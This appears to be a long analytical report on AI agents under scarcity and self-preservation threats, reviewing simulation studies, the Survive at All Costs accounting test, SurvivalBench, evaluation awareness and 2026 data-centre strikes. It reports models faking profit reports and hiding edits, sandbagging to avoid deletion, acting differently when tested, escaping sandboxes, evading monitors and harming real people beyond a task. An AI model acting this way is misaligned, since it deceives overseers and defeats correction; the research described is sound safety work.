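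| Model | Plentiful | Middle | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Scarcity made some models behave worse. Qwen 2.5 72B broke the rule nearly 60% more often when resources were scarce than when they were plentiful. Mohammadi and Yavari found that five of the eleven models changed significantly with the level of supply. For one of the five, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, the change was statistically significant but tiny, from no violations to fewer than one per run. Gemma 3 27B did not change significantly, but its agents took power from hospitals about a dozen times whether or not they needed it.

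In this game, the number of violations depended far more on the model than on the shortage. Under scarcity, the models' averages ranged from 0.1 to 36 violations, while going from plenty to scarcity never raised any model's average by more than 12. When Mohammadi and Yavari compared pairs of models at the same level of supply, about 84% of the pairs differed significantly.

It's also doubtful that need explains the increase. No agent had to break the rule to survive in the plentiful or middle setting, yet about two-thirds of Qwen's extra violations and 85% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's appeared between the first setting and the second. Some agents seem to have misjudged their position. One Gemini agent had 16 units of power, which was ample for the nine or fewer turns it had left, but it described its power as dangerously low and tapped the grid.

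Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the best-behaved models, but only 45% of its agents survived the scarce setting, although an equal split of the battery would have saved them all. Agents could also give each other power, but they almost never did. A model that follows the rule may therefore still be bad at rationing, and both traits would matter to people who depended on it in a real shortage.

### Smaller effects in later experiments

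Two studies from 2026 that compare scarcity with easier conditions find less dramatic effects. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines messages between AI agents that trade in a simulated market. The odds that an agent sent a misaligned message, such as one that misstated the facts, were 1.58 times as high when its stock was in the lowest quarter for that run. If 10% of messages were misaligned at other times, about 15% would be misaligned when stock was low. The ratio was almost the same when the analysis compared each agent only with itself, so the result doesn't arise only because dishonest agents run low on stock more often.

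However, the result depends on who judges the messages. With two replacement judges the ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.4, low enough that chance could explain it, and a three-judge version of the test gave only 1.10. The cause is also unclear. An agent with empty shelves might lie to get supplies, or it might be too busy restocking to check its facts. More checking would help a careless agent but wouldn't stop a dishonest one.

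In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), agents need energy, which real AI systems also consume, to keep running. They use some for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they generate, with larger models using more per token, and regain it by answering exam questions. An agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates some. Each simulation had five agents running small open-weight models and lasted 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated every condition five times.

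To create scarcity, Hansen and colleagues cut the number of questions available per round from 12 to 6. The three smallest models still stayed active for the whole game when the agents were competing. When the agents shared a goal, two of these models earned more energy for each unit they used than they had when questions were plentiful, possibly because they had fewer options to consider. The two larger models ran out of energy in every run, with or without the shortage.

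The goal the researchers set made a much larger difference. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any in either condition. Among agents told to maximise the group's total, one spent 29% of its actions on donations when questions were plentiful, and some shut down after giving away too much. In a separate test, Hansen and colleagues let agents spend a little energy to sabotage a question so that nobody could earn from it. One model did this four times and the others never did. That test used the normal number of questions, so it is unknown whether a shortage would have made sabotage more common.

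AI agents can respond to scarcity without misconduct. In *ALYMPICS* (2023), an early experiment, language models bid against each other for what they needed to survive in the game. When supplies were short, they bid more, as people at an auction probably would, and fewer players survived.

### Attack and theft

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a harsher world on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stand still. It gains 50 by reaching a food source and dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can share energy, send messages, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers described these rules to eight models but never told them to try to survive.

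In the scenario that attracted the most attention, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stands still survives about 20 turns, and it can roughly double that by killing the other at the start. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%, and the other five models never attacked. One agent apologised to the other in the message announcing its attack. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 16.7%.

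These percentages come from very few trials. Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many they ran, but the percentages and the spread of the results both fit six per condition, which would make GPT-4o's 83.3% five trials out of six. They write in their abstract that attack rates passed 80% in the strongest models, but in their table only GPT-4o reached that level. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they class among the larger models, never attacked.

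The trial also has no version with plentiful food, so it measures how violent a model is during a shortage but not whether the shortage caused the violence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still attacked occasionally in a longer simulation with food and up to 60 agents, which gives some reason to doubt that it did.

Masumori and Ikegami also tested whether agents would risk death to carry out an order to collect treasure to the north. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed poison that the researchers described as deadly, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

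The researchers attribute the refusals to a survival instinct. But an agent might also refuse because it reasons that it can't deliver the treasure if it dies. Even the models that always complied got on average only about half as far north as they did on the safe path. The results of the two tests don't suggest a single instinct either. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but walked into the poison whenever it was told to, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away and avoided the poison. How models respond to hunger and poison may also be a poor guide to how they respond when an employer threatens to dismiss them, as in *Survive at All Costs* (2026).

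In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put a robot in an isolated town with its human owner and one other resident. Each had a fixed supply of food and could get more only from the others. The researchers told the robot that avoiding death was its top priority and that it was physically able to rob or steal. They ran the robot on different models, used GPT-4o for the two humans, and tested each combination three times. A program based on another language model then searched the records for wrongdoing.

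A robot running DeepSeek-R1 committed an average of 4.33 violations per run. Most were spying, such as watching a neighbour for a chance to get extra food. The average was 0.67 with DeepSeek-V3, 0.33 with o4-mini and zero with GPT-4o.

Scarcity probably did not cause any of this. The agents starved because they did not eat often enough, even though they had food. Each started with 15 units, enough for five full days, and died on average after one to three days with at least eight units uneaten. When Chen and colleagues made the program feed the agents automatically, the recorded violations disappeared for every model, including DeepSeek-R1, although the town had no more food than before.

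The researchers also ran a test with extreme inequality, in which the robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and the other resident had 100. They collected ten first-day plans from each of three models. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, 17 of them thefts, while o4-mini's contained two and DeepSeek-V3's none. This is better evidence of what a model will do when it has nothing, but again nobody ran the same test with equal shares.

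A model's behaviour in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. GPT-4o was the most violent model on the grid, the most law-abiding in the town and the most successful at conserving fish. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) introduces MoralSim, which places classic games of cooperation and betrayal in settings such as honest reporting under a contract or protecting customers' privacy. GPT-4o mini had the highest morality score in MoralSim, yet its agents took power from hospitals six to eight times per run in DECIDE-SIM. DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent, with one of the two lowest scores in MoralSim and the most violations in the town. No model in MoralSim behaved morally throughout, and models often responded to an opponent's bad behaviour by behaving badly themselves.

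The choice of model matters more than scarcity within DECIDE-SIM, but nobody could use these results to pick a model that would be safe in every shortage. A government would have to test its system on tasks close to its intended job.

### How much the instructions matter

Small changes in wording can outweigh the shortage. Masumori and Ikegami repeated their two-agent trial with one extra sentence, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking altogether, and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried on as before. (The text of the paper reverses the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the table is clear.)

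If there were six trials per condition, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A difference that large would turn up by chance in about 8% of such experiments even if the sentence had no effect, so the result is suggestive at best. Masumori and Ikegami think it may show that GPT-4o's aggression was a genuine survival instinct, since the model attacked less when the danger was only pretend. The sentence could just as easily have prompted the model to act as players do in games where they are supposed to be nice. Either way, if the effect is real, experiments that look like games could make some models appear safer than they would be in a real crisis. It would then matter whether a model can detect that it is in a test without being told.

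Other evidence also suggests that models respond to framing even when the structure of a game stays the same. Failures in GovSim became successes in the rubbish version, which used the same mathematics. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies how groups of agents deplete a shared energy supply, cites earlier findings of this effect.

Mohammadi and Yavari tried to make agents behave better by adding text to their instructions. They gave each agent a number called "cortisol", after the stress hormone, which jumps when the agent taps the forbidden grid and then falls over the next few turns. While the number is high, the program adds a line to the agent's instructions saying that it feels strong guilt and wants to correct its mistake. A similar number, "endorphin", rises when agents meet or share power, and the program then adds a line about satisfaction. The model receives only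 these added lines, so the method doesn't require it to feel anything.

They tested the system on two of the models that broke the rule most often. In the scarce setting, violations fell from 36.0 to 8.2 per run for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Adding a written memory of past guilt lowered them further, to 5.7 and 3.9. In a group of four, 3.9 is about one violation per agent, which makes sense because the message appears only after an agent has broken the rule. Some agents apologised and tried to give away power.

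Mohammadi and Yavari also tested a simpler method, which put the statements about guilt and satisfaction into the instructions from the start, without any changing numbers. For Gemini, this reduced violations under scarcity to 8.5, about the same as with the full system. For Qwen it only reduced them to 20.8, partly because some agents planned to break the rule first and make amends later. When power was plentiful, the simple instruction worked better than the basic guilt system for both models. The advantage of simulated guilt therefore seems to depend on the model and on how scarce supplies are.

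Instructions can make the agents' behaviour better or worse. In the simulated town, a prompt about ethics removed every violation from DeepSeek-R1's first-day plans. But when Chen and colleagues used a prompt designed to override the models' safety training, all four models they tested went from no violations to between 181 and 244. GPT-4o had the most violations, although it had previously seemed the most restrained.

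This is probably more worrying for a collapsed society than any direct effect of scarcity on the models, because nobody would supervise the militias or desperate town councils that wrote instructions for downloaded copies.

### Voting on who must leave

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and deliberately varies scarcity. It extends the GovSim fishing game so that agents can write laws as short computer programs. The simulation tests each law, the agents vote, and the laws that pass take effect. A law can limit catches, move fish between agents' accounts or expel an agent from the group.

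Each of the five agents needs seven fish per round, or 35 in total. In the plentiful version, the lake can supply 50 every round. In the middle version, the supply slowly falls to 32.5, so the agents have to save while fish are still abundant. In the worst version, it drops to 28, exactly enough for four agents.

Rehm ran each model five times in every setting, for a total of 40 runs per setting. Without laws, groups reached the end of the game with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs when fish were plentiful, 5% in the middle version and none in the worst. With laws, the figures were 75%, 5% and 2.5%. The task itself became much harder from one version to the next, so the decline doesn't mean that the agents behaved worse. Self-government seemed to help when fish were plentiful, although the improvement was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. It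 made almost no difference in a severe shortage.

The agents saw expelling members as a way out and often proposed laws to do so, but then voted them down. Bills whose preview named a victim made up 16.9% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of these bills passed. In the worst version, many of them would have expelled two or more agents at once.

To find out what influenced the votes, Rehm tested all eight models on a single law that expelled one agent, collecting 5,760 ballots under many conditions. With no added message, agents accepted their own expulsion 4% of the time when fish were plentiful, 8% in the middle version and 34% in the scarcest. In this test, scarcity made the models more willing to sacrifice themselves, though the attacks on the grid might suggest the opposite.

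Wording again had a larger effect than scarcity, which had moved acceptance of self-expulsion by 30 percentage points. In the worst shortage, a note about duty to the community raised acceptance from 34% to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%, a difference of nearly 90 points between the two notes. Agents' support for expelling someone else also depended more on procedure than on harm. It fell by 28 points when Rehm told them that expulsion required evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when they were told that the expelled agent would die.

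In a further test, Rehm took a law from one of the games and changed when it would take effect. Support rose from 8% of votes when the law expelled someone immediately and the preview named the victim to 55% when the expulsion would happen in a later round and the preview showed no victim. Two-thirds of the agents who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes, so they had not overlooked what the law did.

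This could matter if a government asked AI to help draft rationing rules. An AI adviser might reject a plan that cut off a named village today but approve one that would cut off an unspecified village next winter. Mulgan's survival lotteries have the same structure, since people agree to the formula before they know who will die. However, Rehm used only two laws for these voting tests, and groups of five agents are very different from a government ministry.

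Rehm also tried three ways of helping the groups in the worst shortage. When the models could reason at length before acting, the share of runs that ended without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all of those successful runs involved expelling an agent. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the share to 15%, which was not a statistically significant increase. A shared reserve of 100 fish, enough to feed the whole group for a little under three rounds, also raised it to 27.5%. In ten of the eleven successful runs with a reserve, all five agents remained at the end, and proposals to expel anyone had almost disappeared.

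## Tests in which a crisis threatens the AI system itself

In hard times, an organization may stop paying to run its AI systems. A bankrupt company switches off its AI agents, and a ministry with a shrinking budget may cancel its contract for an AI system or switch to a cheaper one. An agent that handles email or accounts might learn of such plans early, and its access could let it interfere with them.

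An agent can resist shutdown without fearing death, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. But it isn't clear what survival means for a model. If one customer goes bankrupt, the same model keeps working for thousands of others, and copies of its weights still exist. In most tests, the model is still told that its own operation will end.

A threat to a model can change its behaviour even without a wider crisis. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research gave the model o3 a chemistry exam. A hidden note warned that high scorers faced deletion. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the exam, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. *Survive at All Costs*, a March 2026 study led by researchers at Tsinghua University, combines this kind of threat with economic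 trouble.

### An accountant facing dismissal

In the study's first experiment, a language model managed the finances of a fictional company. It could read and rewrite the raw revenue and expense files, and it had to report each year's net profit to the board. The researchers told it that the board would keep it if the company made a profit, but would decommission it and buy a rival product if losses continued. They also told it, in a note marked as secret, that the board compared reports with the raw data but that nobody monitored changes to that data.

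The company made a profit in 2020 and 2021 and a loss in each of the next three years. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5) each went through the five years five times. Every report for a profitable year was accurate. In the first loss-making year, seven of the 20 reports showed a fake profit. The number rose to ten in the second and 14 in the third, when three of the models each faked four of their five reports.

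The company lost about $4.6 million in 2024, but in one run Qwen reported a profit of $1.4 million and said that all figures matched the audited data. GLM reported a profit of $11,000. In total, the models faked 31 reports and overwrote the raw data 23 times, which removed the evidence. When the researchers asked the models whether they had secretly changed the data, GLM confessed and the other three denied it. The researchers describe this as confronting the models with evidence, but in their question they mentioned only that the real profit did not seem to match the report.

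The rise from seven fakes to 14 could mean that pressure builds as losses continue. It could also be because the three bad years came one after another in the same run, so a model that had lied about 2022 may have lied again to protect the first lie. The samples are also so small that four fakes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%.

A bigger problem is that every run included both the threat of dismissal and the secret note. The profitable years don't serve as a comparison, because they had no loss to hide. A model might invent a profit to please the board, or because it took the note as a hint about what to do. The models' written reasoning does mention the threat, and DeepSeek's, for example, included keeping its job as a reason to manipulate the data. Self-preservation is therefore a plausible explanation, but nobody can tell how much difference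 the threat made without a run that left it out.

In other runs, the researchers warned the models that they would also lose their jobs for dishonest work. GLM stopped faking reports, and Qwen faked them in only one run out of five. DeepSeek still faked them in four runs, and Gemini in all five. If the models that still faked reports wanted to keep their jobs, they may have judged that nobody would catch them, as the secret note implied.

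### SurvivalBench

To cover more situations, the researchers built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 short cases that combine 20 fields of work, such as healthcare and military defence, with ten AI roles and five crises. The crises are a superior competitor, the bankruptcy of the organisation that runs the AI, poor performance, a public backlash, and an ethical review that could shut the system down.

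In each case, the AI has two choices. The safe one follows the law but probably ends the AI's operation, while the risky one keeps it running but harms society. In one case, the AI allocates computing resources for a bankrupt social media company. It can carry out the administrator's plan or sabotage the most valuable servers so that they look worthless to anyone assessing the company's assets.

Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the cases. The researchers instructed it to make the risky choice look almost undetectable and to leave out its bad consequences, so the cases make misconduct unusually tempting. Human reviewers judged 84.4% of the cases valid, and the researchers corrected the rest.

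The researchers then asked 20 models to choose twice in each case, once in a "superficial" thought that users would see and once in "true inner thoughts" that nobody would ever know. The table gives results for ten of the models as percentages of all cases, averaged over three rounds.

| Model | Risky choice in shown thought | Risky choice in hidden thought | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
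| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9 | 92.7 | 0.0 |
| Grok-4 | 2.7 | 68.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 62.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3 | 56.4 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 45.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.9 | 43.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 25.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 67.9 |

GPT-5-Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 showed users almost equally safe answers, but their hidden answers differed greatly. Claude refused about a third of the cases, and even among those it answered, it made the risky hidden choice only about 4% of the time.

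The researchers consider frequent refusal a poor way to be safe, because an agent that refuses leaves its work undone. This would be a serious fault in a hospital's system during an emergency. But a model that declines to reveal secret thoughts in a questionnaire won't necessarily refuse to do a hospital's work.

The researchers also conclude that stronger models within a family tend to be riskier. The Gemini models fit this pattern, but the largest Llama model made slightly fewer risky hidden choices than the smallest. The type of crisis also mattered. They single out the ethical review, which threatens the AI without any shortage of money or supplies, as one that led to especially many risky choices.

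A real agent would have more than two options, such as warning its managers or suggesting a cheaper way to run itself. The researchers tried two looser versions of the test. In one, they replaced the detailed actions with a general choice between following the law and preserving itself, and let each model plan what to do. Most models then chose self-preservation more often. DeepSeek-V3.1's hidden rate doubled to 86%, and a judge model found harmful plans in about the same share of its answers. But choosing self-preservation didn't always lead to a harmful plan. Qwen3-8B chose it in half of its hidden thoughts, yet the judge found harmful plans in only 5.5% of its answers.

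In the other version, five models answered 50 cases in their own words instead of choosing between two options, and the judge found harmful behaviour in 70–94% of the cases. So the two-option format probably isn't why these models choose badly. However, all five had already scored high on the main test, and the researchers still asked them for a hidden thought.

### Whether hidden thoughts reveal a motive

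Asking a model for "true inner thoughts" that nobody will ever know is close to asking it for a villain's monologue. Language models have learned from many stories about machines that refuse to die, and a model might write something similar because the prompt seems to call for it.

Some of the answers look like fiction. In one case, while planning its hidden thought, Qwen3-235B wrote that the horror of replacement "would haunt its 'mind'", as if describing a character. The plan also included a note to show that the AI knew its choice was wrong. Qwen3-30B Thinking made the risky choice in a quarter of the thoughts it showed to users and almost never in the hidden ones, which is hard to explain if the model was hiding bad intentions.

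The strongest evidence comes from a later experiment, which the researchers simplified by asking three small models for a single choice instead of a shown and a hidden one. Llama 3.1 8B then chose the risky option in 4.1% of cases, compared with 45.9% of its hidden thoughts in the main test. The rate fell from 25.8% to 8.2% for Qwen3-8B, and from 14.0% to 6.3% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. In these models, more than half of the apparent willingness to do harm seems to depend on being asked for a hidden choice.

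A model with a hidden motive might conceal it in a single answer, because that answer is public. The researchers also offer evidence from inside the same three models. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers prompted each model to answer questions in a self-preserving way and in the opposite way, and used the difference between the two sets of activations to define a direction, called a persona vector. They could then measure how far the activations for any other answer lay in that direction.

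Answers with risky choices lay further along the self-preservation vector than answers with safe ones, in both shown and hidden thoughts. The researchers also added or subtracted the vector while the models ran. For Qwen3-8B, adding twice the vector raised the share of risky choices from 8.8% to 29.2%, and subtracting twice the vector lowered it to 3.1%. For the other two models, the share changed by about one percentage point in either direction.

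This is good evidence that something related to self-preservation influences Qwen3-8B's choices. It doesn't settle whether the hidden thoughts are fiction, because the researchers obtained the vector by telling models to act as if they valued their survival. A model only writing a convincing self-preserving character would probably produce similar activations. The researchers did not test GPT-5-Chat or any other large model this way. They don't claim that models have personalities, and they consider a model's real thoughts beyond the scope of their work.

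A model's reasoning isn't a reliable record of its motives even when nobody has asked it for secrets. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In a British security simulation that Exame also covers, an AI monitor overlooked 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable, but nobody has confirmed this.

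How a model treats a company's files is therefore better evidence than what it writes about its feelings. This makes the accounting experiment more worrying than SurvivalBench, even though the experiment had only 20 runs.

The researchers also tested extra instructions, which may be more relevant to a real crisis than the hidden thoughts. They told models that fulfilling their mission was the most important thing and that shutdown would make them useless. This raised Qwen3-8B's share of risky choices from 8.2% to 46.4% and more than doubled the shares for the other two small models. The manager of a failing hospital could easily write similar instructions without meaning to encourage misconduct. Reminding models of the benefits they had brought to society also increased risky choices, though by less. The researchers had asked for a similar reminder in every SurvivalBench case, which may have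 raised the shares of risky choices in the main results.

### Models that recognise a test

SurvivalBench's prompt begins by describing each case as a scenario simulation, so the models could tell that no real hospital or company was at stake. Newer models often suspect that a case is simulated even when the prompt doesn't say so. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

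A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested, reject it and carry on as usual. If it does change its behaviour, it may behave worse. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that all six models they compared respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar real work with OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in their reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

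The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning itself as an attack. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* therefore concludes that such tests are useful for comparing models.

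This suggests that survival tests could underestimate or overestimate misbehavior. A model that takes the accounting experiment for a test of honesty may report the losses there but falsify them for a real company. If it thinks the examiner wants it to survive by cunning, it may commit a fraud that it would never attempt in real work. The percentages in SurvivalBench are therefore poor estimates of how often an AI would misbehave in a crisis, though the differences between models may still be informative.

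A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

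In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran versions of this task in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think everything is simulated.

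This kind of mistake could be more common in a real collapse. Tests of AI systems often include emergencies, contradictory data and tools that fail for no clear reason. An AI system in a country whose government and power grid were failing would encounter much the same things. It might conclude that the emergency was only a test, and take risks with people's lives that it would not take under normal conditions. No experiment has tested this, but the July incident makes it more than a theoretical worry.

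### Differences between model generations

*Survive at All Costs* tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. Late-2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, give some idea of the changes. OpenAI lists several kinds of failure that its tests of GPT-6.2 cover, including bypassing restrictions, misleading users and taking destructive actions. A threatened agent might do any of these, but the list doesn't mention threats to the model's own operation.

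Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and they could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The models escaped to finish a task, not to avoid shutdown. But if this drop of more than 90% within one model family is real, it is unsafe to assume that results from 2025 describe the models of 2026, let alone those that might be running during a collapse.

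It's hard to know whether the change is real, because Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. On the July incident, XenoSpectrum reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in later tests because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

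Anthropic has tried to measure this with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test seemed to shape a real decision, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, the 3.1% could reflect either better training or a model that has become better at appearing safe during tests. OpenAI has a similar problem. Its system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

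In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" because of real incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Newer models may be less likely to try to escape on their own but better at escaping when told to. UK AISI instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that a pre-release Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out without triggering an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. An organisation that had lost most of its staff would rely heavily on automatic monitors like this one.

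### Separating scarcity from the threat of shutdown

In the accounting experiment, the company's losses and the agent's dismissal always happened together. A better experiment would vary them separately and keep the temptation to lie the same. Suppose an agent has to report whether its company met a sales target, and the company always misses by 10%. In half of the runs, the company has enough cash for ten years, and in the other half it has enough for one month. Within each half, the researchers tell some agents that they will be dismissed if the company misses the target, and promise the rest that they will keep running whatever happens.

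The promise that the agent will keep running has to be convincing, because the agent may work out that it will stop when the company does. The researchers could tell it that another organisation has already agreed to take it over. If the agent doesn't believe the promise, it would see every shortage as a threat to itself, and the experiment would again mix the effects of scarcity with the effects of that threat.

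Suppose agents in such a test lie in 5% of runs when they have plenty of cash and a secure job, in 15% when only cash is short, and in 30% when only their jobs are at risk. The shortage alone adds 10 percentage points, and the threat alone adds 25. If the two effects added up, agents facing both would lie in 40% of runs. A rate of 60% would mean that a threat to the AI increases lying more in a shortage than in normal times, which is the result that would matter most for a collapsing society.

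To test whether the agent lies to save itself, the researchers could run another version in which they tell it that the board has already decided to replace it and that nothing in the report can change this. If the agent lied as often as it did when a lie could save it, self-preservation would be a poor explanation. The researchers would also need runs without the secret note about monitoring, to find out how many agents cheat only after a hint that they won't be caught.

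All this would take many more than five runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between lying rates of 40% and 60%, the researchers would need nearly 100 runs of each version. They should repeat the experiment with each new model, since the effect could change as much as the sandbox results did.

More realistic material would make models less likely to recognise a test. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and lets different models continue from the same point, while another model imitates the responses of the software tools. Researchers could do the same with records from companies that later went bankrupt and from similar companies that survived. The models might still notice flaws in the imitated tools, as OpenAI has found. Researchers would therefore have to record how often each version made a model suspect a test, because if the bankruptcy version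 looked more artificial, that alone could change the model's behaviour.

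## What recent wars and shortages have done to AI

In 2026 the Iran war knocked out working data centres and cut off much of the world's supply of a gas that chipmakers need, which makes it a partial test of the claim that a crisis slows AI down. The war in Ukraine is better evidence of how much people under pressure will leave to machines. The world economy kept working through both wars, so neither comes close to a global collapse.

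### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states, and some of the drones hit data centres of Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to banks, governments and other customers.

Reports disagree about the dates and the number of sites, partly because Amazon released the facts in stages. According to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, outages in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) began on Sunday 1 March. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck a data centre at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time, late afternoon in the UAE. The Stack reported that a site in Bahrain went offline on Monday 2 March. W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) shows that Amazon first blamed drones at 4.19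 p.m. Pacific time that day, already 3 March in the Gulf. Amazon said drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and another had landed close to the one in Bahrain. Some later articles mention missiles or count only two sites, but Amazon was in the best position to know.

The blasts damaged buildings and power lines, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. At the first site, the fire department also shut off the generators. Even a data centre with two days of stored diesel can lose power within minutes if firefighters don't allow its generators to run.

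Amazon designs its network to survive the loss of a building. It groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate "availability zones" that can take over one another's work. If three equal zones each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two can absorb its work by running at 90%. If two fail, the third would have to run at 180%. This is roughly what happened in the UAE, where heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* reports that two of the three zones were badly impaired. Across the affected sites, Amazon listed 25 services as interrupted and 34 more as impaired. Having separate zones protects a region well against a fire or a burst pipe, but much less against a war, because the zones lie within 100 kilometres of each other.

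*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the Gulf after the attacks. Customers elsewhere barely noticed. The Associated Press report *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Amazon failures, in which faulty software caused outages around the world. Drone damage is limited to the sites that are hit, unlike a bad software update, which can reach every region.

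The strikes did little direct damage to AI. The sites were ordinary cloud facilities, much smaller than the data centres that companies build for AI, and there is no report that anyone was training a leading model in them.

### Six months without a repair

Two days after the first strike, Amazon said that recovery work in the UAE was progressing but that it expected repairs to be slow. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reported in September that more than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and that Amazon had restored five in each country.

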